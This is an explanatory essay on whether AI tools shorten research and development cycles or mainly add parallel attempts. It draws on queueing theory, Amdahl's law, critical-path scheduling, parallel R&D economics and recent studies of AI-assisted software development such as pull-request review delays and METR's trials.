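# Do AI tools shorten research and development cycles, or only add parallel attempts?

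## What sets the length of a development cycle

Research and development turns an idea into a new product, program, drug or scientific result. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now do part of this work, such as writing code, drafting designs, searching the literature and analysing data, often in a small fraction of the time a person would need. The remaining steps, including funding decisions, committee approvals, safety reviews and trials, have their own timetables. Whether faster tools bring results sooner depends on how these two groups of steps fit together. Engineers and operations researchers worked out most of the relevant theory decades before the tools existed.

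In *Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders*, Loch and Terwiesch (1999) followed the engineering changes to a climate control system while a car maker was developing a new vehicle. An engineering change is a correction to a part, drawing or program that the company has already released, usually made because a prototype test found a problem. Engineers propose a new design, a specialist simulates it, an accountant checks the cost, the project manager approves it and a purchaser orders the new parts. The work on one change typically took no more than two weeks, but the whole process took several weeks or months, and in extreme cases over a year.

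Loch and Terwiesch built a simplified model of the process to find out where the time went. In the model, 20 changes arrive each week, and the average change needs about five hours of work but takes 56 working hours, almost a week and a half, to complete.

| Stage | Work on one change | Average time at the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Design proposal (two engineers) | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Simulation (one specialist) | 1.6 hours, plus set-up | 25 hours |
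| Cost check | 45 minutes | runs alongside the wait for approval |
| Project manager's approval | 10 minutes | 20 hours |
| Purchasing | 45 minutes | 8 hours |

Suppose an AI tool now writes the design proposal instantly, so the average change takes 53 hours instead of 56. If the engineers use their free hours to send 22 designs a week to simulation instead of 20, the specialist, who spends 1.85 hours on each one including set-up, would need 40.7 hours in a 40-hour week. The backlog would grow as long as the engineers kept up that rate.

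A cycle runs from the decision to try something to a usable, accepted result. Its cycle time is the calendar time it takes, including waiting. Its working time is the part of the cycle time when somebody or something is working on it. *From Project to Process Management* models a development organisation as a network of workstations and divides a project's time in the same way, into time receiving work and time queueing for it. An attempt is one idea, design, change, application or experiment that enters a cycle. Throughput is the number of attempts completed per unit of time, however long each one takes. A gate is a point where an attempt must wait for a decision, review or test before continuing.

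A faster tool cuts working time at some step, which can affect the rest of the process in three ways. Cycle time may fall. It may stay the same while throughput rises, because the same people run more attempts at the old speed, which is useful when one success among many attempts is enough. Or the extra attempts may pile up at a gate, so that every attempt waits longer, including those made without the tool.

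### The critical path and Amdahl's law

The standard method for finding which steps set the length of a project dates from the 1950s, when a computer company and the chemical firm DuPont looked for a way to plan large engineering projects. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, draw each job as an arrow and connect the arrows so that no job starts before the jobs it depends on have ended. The earliest a job can start is when the last of the jobs directly before it finishes. Working forward through the diagram gives the shortest possible time for the whole project, and working backward from the end date gives the latest time each job can finish without delaying the rest. Jobs that have exactly as much time available as they need are critical, and they form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish, called the critical path. The other jobs have float, meaning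 they can run a little late without delaying the project.

Kelley and Walker also include waiting in the diagram. They treat the delivery of materials or plans and the "authorization of funds" as jobs like any other, so a funding decision can lie on the critical path.

A tool that shortens a job with float saves labour but no calendar time. Shortening a critical job brings the end date forward, but only up to a point, because a parallel chain of jobs may then become the longest. *Linear programming*, a paper published by the Project Management Institute, treats this as the main difficulty in speeding up large projects.

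Where the steps simply follow one another, a short formula gives the gain. It comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the hope that many processors working side by side would make computers vastly faster. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed went on what he called data management housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. Programmers might halve that share, he thought, and could hardly cut it to a third. The sequential remainder would then limit the total gain to a factor of five to seven, however many processors handled everything else. His article contains no equation, but the argument is now familiar as Amdahl's law:

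speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original cycle that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a project takes 60 weeks, with 20 spent making a prototype and 40 spent waiting and testing, so f is one third. If a tool makes prototyping four times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (2/3 + 1/12), or 1.33, and the project takes 45 weeks. If prototyping becomes ten times faster, the project takes 42 weeks. Speeding up prototyping alone can't bring the project below 40 weeks.

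*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies the same formula to AI-generated chip designs. If writing a candidate design takes a fifth of the time needed to get a change accepted, a tool that writes 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25. The one-fifth share is an assumption, not a measurement. Wang notes that AI speeds up a larger share of the time once it also helps with specification, debugging or verification, so the low limit applies to a tool with a narrow job and doesn't rule out large gains from AI in general.

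The share f in the formula is a share of calendar time, and people who estimate it from their own working day will set it far too high. In the car maker's model, the design proposal accounts for around 40 percent of the work on a change but 5 percent of the time the change takes.

Amdahl's law also assumes that nothing overlaps. Suppose the 60-week project needs a test rig that is ordered on the first day and arrives after 12 weeks. As long as making the prototype takes 20 weeks, the delivery doesn't delay the project. Once a tool cuts the making to 5 weeks, the team has to wait for the rig, and the project takes 52 weeks instead of the 45 that the formula gives. Overlap can also shorten a project by rearranging its critical path. *Time as a Primary System Metric*, a National Academies text, attributes the shorter cycles of Japanese car makers to manufacturing engineers who began assessing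 the designers' preliminary information early, while American and European competitors had their engineers wait for finished designs.

Another objection concerns how people use the capacity they gain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, but it also considers Gustafson's law, another rule from computing. On that view, people can use agents to solve more routine problems in the same time instead of solving a fixed set sooner. A team that does this sends more attempts to the gates, which may change the 40 weeks of waiting and testing that Amdahl's law holds constant.

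### Queues at a gate

Queueing theory addresses how long an attempt spends at a busy gate, and its best-known theorem is Little's law. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) states that the average number of items in a system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. The law follows because both averages come from the same total, the number of weeks each item spends in the system, summed over all items. Dividing this total by the length of the period in weeks gives the average number present, while dividing it by the number of items gives the average stay. The law holds for any order of service and does not require steady arrivals.

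Managers usually rearrange the equation so that throughput equals work in process divided by cycle time. Higher throughput therefore requires more work in process, a shorter cycle time, or both. If a company announces twice as many finished projects a year, it may have halved its cycle time, or it may have twice as many projects under way, each as slow as before, and it is impossible to tell which from the announcement alone.

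Little's law ties the averages together without predicting any of them. For a prediction one needs a model of the queue, and the simplest has a single reviewer, attempts that arrive at random and reviews of varying length. The average time an attempt spends at the gate, review included, is then

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in attempts per week. The table applies this to a gate with capacity for 10 reviews a week, where the review itself takes a tenth of a week, or half a working day. Little's law supplies the last column.

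| Arrivals per week | Average time at the gate | Average number at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| more than 10 | keeps growing | keeps growing |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a week adds less than a fifth to the reviewer's work but quadruples the time each attempt spends waiting and being reviewed. With 11 arrivals a week, the line grows by one attempt every week, so after a year a new attempt has about 52 others ahead of it and waits more than five weeks.

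Attempts can wait even when the reviewer can handle more than arrives, because both the arrivals and the work are irregular. A reviewer who runs out of work on Tuesday cannot save the idle hours for Thursday, when six attempts come in together. Loch and Terwiesch contrast this with an assembly line, where parts arrive at even intervals and every step takes the same time, so the line can run at full capacity without a queue. In their more general formula, the wait grows with the irregularity of the arrivals and of the work. The simple formula above applies when the time between arrivals and the time each job takes both have a standard deviation equal to their average, which they consider a reasonable estimate for engineering changes.

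Many organisations deliberately run near the steep end of this curve. Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012) reports from surveys in executive courses that the average product-development manager plans to use more than 98 percent of capacity. At that level, a half-day review at the gate in the table would take five weeks. The article also describes a large drug company whose scientists waited three to four months for animal tests that took little more than a week. They waited because the company judged its testing department by how efficiently it used its resources, so the department kept itself fully busy.

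Because the curve is steep, a small reduction in work at a busy step can also shorten the time spent there considerably. Simulation is the bottleneck of the car maker's process, the step with the least capacity for the work arriving at it, and the specialist there spends part of the day preparing files that ordinary engineers could prepare. When Loch and Terwiesch shift this preparation to the engineers in their model, the specialist's work on a change falls from 1.85 hours to 1.6, and the average time at simulation falls from 25 hours to 8. The specialist can now handle 0.625 changes an hour, 0.5 arrive, and 1 / (0.625 − 0.5) is 8. Some of the gain comes from ending batching, since the specialist no longer has to collect similar changes in pairs to save on set-up. Taking a quarter of an hour off each simulation saves 17 hours and adds about one for the engineers, while abolishing the design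 work altogether saves only 3. A tool for people who check attempts can therefore shorten the cycle far more than a much more impressive tool for people who make them. Amdahl's law does not capture this effect because it keeps the time for the remaining work fixed.

When candidates arrive faster than they can be checked, it makes sense to admit fewer of them. According to Wang, the queue is stable if the load is below 1, where the load is the number of candidates per week, times the share admitted to the resource-intensive check, times the work each check takes, divided by the number of people or machines doing the checking. If AI tools triple the number of candidates, a company must triple its checking capacity, shorten the check or admit a smaller share. Otherwise, Wang warns, the number of accepted changes can fall even as the number of candidates rises. Little describes a similar breakdown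 in computer servers, where keeping track of a long queue takes up capacity. Beyond a certain load, this slows the service and makes the queue even longer.

### Gates that open on fixed dates

In the car maker's model, the project manager needs only a little over three hours to approve a week's changes. But changes wait an average of 20 working hours, or half a week, for approval, because they become ready at random times and the manager decides on them only at the weekly team meeting. The meeting is a calendar gate, which is an approval step that happens only on fixed dates. Quarterly committees and annual budgets are other examples.

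At a calendar gate, faster work brings a decision forward only if it gets the project ready for an earlier meeting. Suppose a committee meets every 13 weeks and work on each project starts just after a meeting. A project with 10 weeks of work gets its decision in week 13. If a tool cuts the work to 2 weeks, the decision still comes in week 13. A project with 15 weeks of work misses that meeting and waits until week 26. Cutting its work to 12 weeks, a much smaller reduction, brings the decision forward by 13 weeks.

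How much a tool shortens the cycle depends on when projects start. If they start at random points in the quarter, the tool will get some of them to an earlier meeting and others not, and the average saving over many projects will equal the working time saved. But if projects are funded at one quarterly meeting and judged at the next, they all start just after a meeting, and the tool can shorten the cycle only by whole quarters.

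A team that finishes in week 2 and cannot get a decision before week 13 is unlikely to stay idle. It could prepare five more proposals of the same size before the committee meets, which is the second of the three outcomes, more attempts at the old speed. The committee would then face six proposals instead of one, and if its agenda has no room for them, the calendar gate would also have a queue. Making decisions in bulk also delays later steps. The car maker's project manager releases about 20 changes at once, and the purchaser needs the next two days to process them. A change spends an average of 8 hours in purchasing, compared with the 1 hour that Loch and Terwiesch calculate for an even flow.

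### Rules, attention and nature

Gates hold up an attempt for one of three reasons. A rule may require a decision, or allow one only on certain dates. The attempt may have to wait until someone has time for it. Or a natural process may take time, as when cells grow, a wound heals or doctors follow patients for years to see whether a treatment lasts. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists examples of most of these from biomedical research: ethics approval for studies on people and animals, biosafety approval for work on pathogens, legal agreements between universities over data and materials, waiting lists at shared laboratory facilities, and experiments that fail and have to start again. The approvals and agreements alone take many months. In economics, Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) mentions that a project on United States administrative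 data may need the Census Bureau's approval at the start and a disclosure process at the end, and a tool that writes the statistical code in between shortens neither.

People with the authority to change a rule can shorten the delay it causes. A committee can meet monthly instead of quarterly, or let one of its members decide the simple cases. Loch and Terwiesch saw project managers at the car maker approve changes on the spot while walking round the engineers' desks. In their model, checking the cost of a change, approving it and ordering the parts takes 10 hours instead of 28 when a single manager does all three, with no increase in total working hours. Such a reform may remove the protection the rule was meant to give. The car maker refused to drop the accountant's check because it considered control over the cost of changes too important.

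When reviewers' attention is scarce, a team can add reviewers, reduce the work per review or leave some slack in the schedule. The slack need not be large. If the simulation specialist works up to two hours' overtime in a busy week and goes home early in a quiet one, the average time at simulation falls from 25 hours to 14. *Six Myths of Product Development* notes that the manufacturer 3M has for decades scheduled its developers at 85 percent of capacity. AI tools can help reviewers directly by preparing cases or doing part of the checking. Wang cautions that several models may share the same training data and misread a requirement in the same way, in which case running a flawed check through all of them adds little confidence. Automatic checks are safest as a filter before the reviewer, with the required final check left in place.

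Cells do not divide faster when a project has more authority or staff. For this reason, Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, separates experiments and data from thinking, and gives collecting samples from the ocean floor as one example. Researchers can run several slow experiments side by side, start them earlier, or look for an early sign that predicts the final result well enough to act on. They would do well to check first how much of the delay comes from the natural process itself. The drug company's scientists waited three to four months for their animal tests, but the animals accounted for little more than a week of that.

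## What parallel attempts can and cannot replace

A tool that makes attempts cheaper without speeding up the gates still lets a company run more attempts at once. How much calendar time this saves depends on whether the company needs one success or several that build on one another.

Suppose an attempt takes two years and has a 10 percent chance of success. A team that runs one attempt at a time needs ten attempts on average, which takes 20 years. If the team runs ten at a time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, so it needs an average of 1.54 rounds, or 3.1 years. Now suppose the team needs five successes that each build on the last, as with successive generations of a device. Each generation takes at least two years, so all five take at least ten years, however many attempts the team runs at a time.

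| Attempts at once | Cycle time | Average time to one success | Average time to five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 20 years | 100 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 3.1 years | 15.4 years |
| 100 | 2 years | 2.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 1.5 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 2.0 years | 10.0 years |

When a team needs only one success, running ten times as many attempts at once saves nearly as much time as making each cycle ten times as fast. It costs more, because the team has already paid for the whole round by the time it learns that one attempt has worked. On average, the team uses about 15 attempts, instead of the ten it would use running them one at a time. Beyond 100 attempts at once, adding more saves almost no time, and only a shorter cycle helps.

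These figures assume that the gates handle ten attempts as quickly as one, but a busy gate will take longer. They also assume that the attempts fail independently. If all ten rest on the same wrong hypothesis, they will all fail, and after two years the team will have learned no more than it would have from a single attempt.

### Rival prototypes

Economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the United States Air Force, made the case for parallel attempts in the 1950s. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended them when the technical advance is large, when nobody knows which of several designs is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Where time matters, Nelson also advised both running more projects side by side and spending faster on each.

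*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) returns to a worked example from Nelson's 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and its test flights show whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops a good design if it has one and otherwise has to finish a poor one.

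| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two side by side | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three side by side | $91 million | 46 months |
| Five side by side | $104 million | 42 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

A second prototype saves more than it costs, because it lowers the risk of having to finish a poor design from 60 percent to 36 percent. If a month's delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, three prototypes are best. The last row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson compared parallel plans only with a single prototype and left out the option of building a second one only if the first disappoints. All the parallel plans cost more than that option but finish sooner.

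While each prototype takes 20 months, no number of them brings this project below 40 months. Suppose a tool cuts the cost of a prototype by 90%, to $1 million, but doesn't make it faster to build. At Nelson's price for delay, the Air Force should then build seven, and the expected time falls from 46 months to 41. If the tool instead halved the time for a prototype and left the cost alone, three prototypes would still be best and the project would take 36 months, a saving of 10 months rather than 5.

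The case for working on several designs in parallel is that people are bad at predicting which one will succeed. The American atomic bomb project began with five methods of producing the fissionable material and carried four into production. According to Scherer, experts' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

### Searching in sequence or in batches

A team that tries its options one at a time can stop as soon as it has a good enough result. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order for such a search. Each option has a reservation price, the guaranteed payoff that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking that payoff and paying to try the option. The searcher should try options in descending order of reservation price and stop when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining option.

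The rule can favour an option that looks worse by every ordinary measure. In Weitzman's example, a company considers two production processes and will use only one. Developing alpha costs 15, takes one period, and yields savings of 100 or 55 with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20, takes two periods, and yields savings of 240 with a probability of 20 percent and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10 percent a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The company should still develop omega first, because a saving of 240 would make alpha unnecessary, and it can develop alpha if omega fails. By Weitzman's formula, the reservation prices are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. The advantage is small, with an expected value of 56.3 for starting with omega and 55.9 for starting with alpha.

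Reservation prices rise when trials become cheaper. So if a tool makes trials cheaper but no faster, a company that runs them one at a time has a reason to keep searching longer, and it may end up with a better product but finish later.

Weitzman left out parallel search, which he thought very hard to model well. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, added it for a simpler problem, in which exactly one of N candidate designs is the best and a test shows whether a given candidate is the one. The team tests the candidates in batches, starting with the likeliest, and stops when it finds the winner. Large batches save time but waste tests. If c is the cost of a test and d the cost of waiting for one round of results, the best number of batches is

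n = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2Nc/d), rounded down

and never more than N. The table applies the formula to 100 equally likely designs when every week of delay costs $2,000.

| Cost of a test | Length of a test | Best plan | Average time | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 weeks | 3 batches, of 53, 33 and 14 | 16 weeks | 70 |
| $100 | 10 weeks | all 100 at once | 10 weeks | 100 |
| $1,000 | 1 week | 10 batches, shrinking from 19 to 1 | 4 weeks | 57 |
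| $100 | 1 week | 3 batches, of 53, 33 and 14 | 1.6 weeks | 70 |

If tests become ten times cheaper, the company should run them all at once, but the search will still take at least ten weeks, the length of a single test. If tests instead become ten times faster, the company should run them in small batches, which takes four weeks and uses fewer tests than before. Loch and colleagues call this second approach "fast-sequential". They describe drug companies moving toward parallel testing, from five or ten compounds per round to hundreds or thousands, after new methods made each compound far cheaper to produce and test. Car makers could move toward fast-sequential testing because computer simulation had cut the wait for a test result to almost nothing.

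A product's design also affects how much of a project has to happen in sequence. Loch and colleagues repeat an example from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of research on decision-making, about a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by blind trial would take about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. Ten people could then take one dial each and finish within 100 tries apiece. Without the clicks, ten people sharing the work would each still need about 5 billion billion tries on average. Extra attempts help most when a team can test the parts of a product separately.

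### Choosing the best of many

Often many of the possible attempts would work, and the team wants the best one. Suppose their quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten attempts then has an expected quality of 1.54, and the best of 100 has 2.51. Another 900 attempts add only 0.73.

A second round can improve quality far more than a larger first one. If the team tries ten variations on the best of its first ten attempts, and their quality varies just as widely around that of the best attempt, the expected quality after two rounds is 3.08. A single round would need more than 500 attempts to match that.

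All this assumes that the team can tell which attempt is best. In practice, it picks the one that scores highest in some review or test, and part of a high score is luck. If scores and true quality are both normally distributed, the expected gain is multiplied by the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing from ten attempts yields 0.5 × 1.54, or 0.77 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.25, choosing from 100 yields only 0.63, and matching the first result would take over 500 attempts. A company that avoids a queue by giving reviewers a tenth of the time for each attempt may therefore choose a worse product, even though it has more to choose from.

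Adding more attempts stays worthwhile for longer when a few results are worth far more than the rest. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of all profits in the samples economists have studied. He simulated this with a dartboard that had 100 very unequal payoffs. Across 40 versions of the board, the average payoff was $7,032, and the largest on each board averaged $334,532. When each throw cost $4,000 or less, average profit was highest at 100 throws, the most he tried. On average, about 36 of those 100 throws added nothing because they hit a payoff that an earlier throw had already taken.

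### Duplicated research

The same waste appears in the economics of growth, where it has a number attached to it. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that many models of the time wrongly predicted faster growth from a larger research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation that he introduced as

growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

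where A is the level of technology, I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is below 1, they produce less than twice as much, for instance because several firms race for the same patent. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

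Estimates of λ are low and vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. At that value, ten times the research input yields only 1.6 times the output. Studies that measured input by labour tended to find higher values, and studies of rich countries alone found lower ones. The older estimates collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.10 to 0.56. At 0.56, ten times the input would yield 3.6 times the output.

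Economists may know less than even this range suggests. Erdil and colleagues point out that a useful measure of research input should at least allow economists to reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort made no difference. They add that often no available measure does this. One difficulty is counting all the relevant research. For example, lighting became cheaper because of better generators as well as new kinds of bulb, and economists who wanted to study it could not assemble a data series for all the work that contributed.

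The equation still helps distinguish faster research from more researchers, because λ applies only to research done at the same time. If every step of research, including waiting, took half as long, each year would hold two years' worth of research, and output would double whatever λ was. Doubling the number of researchers instead, with a λ of 0.2, would raise output by 15 percent.

Some duplication is worthwhile because two teams are more likely than one to solve the same problem. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* shows this benefit in a simple probability model, but also shows that competing firms may duplicate far more than is useful. Cheap AI attempts could worsen this excess if many companies put similar questions to the same few models.

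### Learning between attempts

When attempts run in parallel, a team cannot use one failure to improve the others. Take the two-year attempts again, and suppose each failure teaches the team enough to raise the next attempt's chance of success by ten percentage points, starting from 10 percent. Running one attempt at a time now takes 7.3 years on average instead of 20. Running ten at a time still takes no more than 3.1 years on average, but it requires over ten attempts, while the sequential team needs fewer than four. The lost learning therefore makes this project more expensive but not slower. It does slow a project whose early attempts have almost no chance, because the first parallel round is then mostly a slow way to learn what a single attempt would have shown.

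Loch and colleagues have given opposite answers about whether unreliable tests make parallel testing more attractive. In their 1999 manuscript, they argue that it becomes more attractive because a team learns little from an unreliable test and so loses little by not waiting for the result. In the abstract of the published article, they state that it becomes less attractive.

Parallel teams can recover some of the learning by sharing results while they work. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), groups of four AI agents tried to write faster programs for standard computing tasks. Agents that shared their experience produced a faster program than agents working independently in five of seven comparisons, and a slower one in the other two. When the agents also had different research roles, they did better in all seven. But sharing does not remove the waste. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared three AI "laboratories"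 working in parallel with one working alone. The three reached each level of accuracy sooner, but they wrote 120 papers to reach 79.8 percent, while the single laboratory reached 78.2 percent with 40.

Working in sequence does not guarantee learning either. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) gave language models five problems, such as packing circles into a square, and compared successive improvement with independent parallel tries at the same computing budget. Some sequential methods beat the parallel tries and others lost to them, and the winners varied by problem. The sequential runs tended to get stuck, with each proposal more like the last. Using the first part of the budget for parallel tries and then improving the best of them in sequence helped consistently, raising the results of three leading systems by 2 to 21 percent.

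Dividing the attempts into rounds can raise expected profit even if nobody learns anything from a failure. In one of Scherer's calculations, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of a success worth $25,000 a year. A company that has to run all its trials in the first year should run 108, which gives it a 66 percent chance of success. If it can spread them over two years, it should plan for up to 174, because an early success would make the second half unnecessary. Its chance of success rises to 83 percent and its expected profit increases substantially, although the search takes an average of 1.4 years instead of one. Adding a third or fourth year makes little difference to the profit.

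## A software company that set out to double its output

Researchers can check these ideas against detailed records in software development. A programmer proposes a change to a program's code by submitting a pull request. A colleague usually reviews it, and after approval the programmer merges it into the shared code. The review is a gate, and the company's systems log when each pull request enters and leaves it.

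In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025. In April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the average was 44.3, 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure of output, rose by a factor of 2.31.

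People can meet a target like this without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into two. He and colleagues found little sign of that. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests in general. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. None of this shows that the added code was worth writing, and AI tools may use more lines than a person would for the same purpose. The company's spending on one of the tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

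### How much of the increase came from AI

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer first used an AI tool. Developers started in different months, so the comparison could also include colleagues who were not using AI at the time. If everyone submits 10 percent more pull requests in some month, perhaps because of the target, the calculation subtracts that 10 percent and counts only AI users' additional gains as the effect of AI. By this estimate, a developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and rose further with continued use. By April 2026 it was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI.

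Users and non-users shared an increase of about 1.4 times (2.09 divided by 1.46), most of it in early 2026. AI may have caused some of this too. Automated reviewers checked pull requests from both groups, and some supposed non-users had AI tools that were not covered by the usage logs. Of the 113 developers recorded in the logs as never having used AI, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. But the shared increase may also have had other causes, such as growing pressure to meet the target. If AI caused all of the shared increase, its effect is the full 2.09 times, and if it caused none, the effect is only 1.46 times. He and colleagues did not have enough data to tell where between these two figures it falls.

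The true effect could also be smaller than the lower figure. A stricter method, which estimates what AI users would have done without AI using only data from months before developers started using it, gives an effect of around 1.2 times. This estimate is imprecise because few developers were still not using AI by early 2026, and He and colleagues think it understates a benefit that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but the tools were not assigned at random, so developers who were becoming more productive anyway may have used AI more.

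Two studies at Microsoft also found increases, though smaller than a doubling. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, compared 16,223 engineers with themselves from week to week between February and December 2025. In weeks when engineers used Copilot heavily, they completed 40.5 percent more pull requests than in weeks without it, for the same time spent coding and browsing the web. The increase was largest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, so it probably didn't come from splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. But engineers may have used the assistant most in weeks when their tasks suited it.

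*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers who began using AI agents in January 2026. These agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Over the next four months, the engineers merged about 24 percent more pull requests than the model predicted they would have without the agents, and the gain did not clearly fade. Most of them already had access to other forms of Copilot, so the 24 percent is only what the agents added. Everyone on both research teams works for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot.

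Both Microsoft studies count a pull request only if it is completed within 28 days, and one merged after 27 days counts as much as one merged within an hour. The results would have been the same if every additional pull request had taken longer than usual, as long as each was completed within the 28 days. The studies are therefore evidence of higher throughput but not of a shorter cycle.

Comments from Microsoft's engineers suggest how throughput can rise without each task finishing much sooner. One senior developer told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that a coding assignment often took five to ten rounds of clarification with the agent and several more to deal with errors, with each round lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The developer found the delay acceptable because it left time to review other people's code or attend a meeting. Because the agent needs little attention while it works, the developer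 can have several tasks under way, which is a small version of running attempts in parallel.

### Experiments on working time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoided self-selection by randomly deciding whether developers could use AI on each task. Its first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), covered 246 real tasks that 16 developers had listed from software projects they knew well. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

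The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Its projects were also large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. He and colleagues likewise found an uncertain gain of only about 12 percent in the company's older code, compared with 44 percent in repositories started since 2022.

METR began a second trial in August 2025. As METR (2026) reports, ten developers from the original group now took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for this reason, and those were likely the ones where AI would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer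 productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a time saving of 6 percent across all tasks and 12 percent on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Parallel work also made time harder to measure. Some participants started an unrelated task while an agent worked on the first, and found it difficult to report how long each had taken. A developer might work for only 20 minutes on a task with a cycle time of three hours.

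A large saving on individual tasks also doesn't mean an equally large gain in useful output. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they would not have bothered with before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data they could have inspected without one. These are people's own estimates, and the developers in METR's first trial overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points.

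METR's trials counted the time developers spent on a task before and after review, but not the time a pull request waited for a reviewer, so they measured working time rather than cycle time.

### From the first commit to the merge

He and colleagues did measure the waiting. They divided the life of a pull request into three phases, starting from the first commit, when the programmer first saves the code to the project's history. They then compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The table gives the differences after the company set its target.

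| Phase | Time for AI-authored pull requests |
|---|---|
| First commit to submission | 3 percent shorter |
| Submission to first human review | 15 percent longer |
| First human review to merge or closure | 20 percent longer |
| First commit to merge or closure | 22 percent longer |

The percentages are averages over pull requests, so they can't be added together like hours. The first phase also leaves out work done before the first commit. If an agent writes most of a change before then, the time saved will not appear in the table, and the 3 percent is a poor measure of how much faster people write code with AI.

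The delay after submission is harder to dismiss. AI-authored pull requests drew about 9 percent more comments from people but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers looked more closely, not that there was more to correct. The company did not randomly assign changes to AI, so the AI-written ones may also have been more complicated in ways that adjusting for size does not capture.

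How much such a delay matters depends on whether each pull request has to wait for the one before it. Suppose a new feature needs ten pull requests, each taking half a day to write and one day to get through review. If a programmer can keep writing while earlier ones are under review, the feature takes 6 days. If the programmer has to merge each one before starting the next, it takes 15. Now suppose a tool halves the writing time but reviews take 20 percent longer. The feature then takes 3.7 days if writing and review can overlap, and 14.5 if they can't. A team whose changes depend on one another may therefore write code twice as fast but deliver only slightly sooner.

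Both AI-authored and other pull requests could have slowed as the queue grew, and comparing the two groups would not show it. He and colleagues therefore tracked the 90th percentile of cycle time among merged pull requests, which is the time that the slowest tenth exceeded. It rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026, possibly because the company had cleared its backlog.

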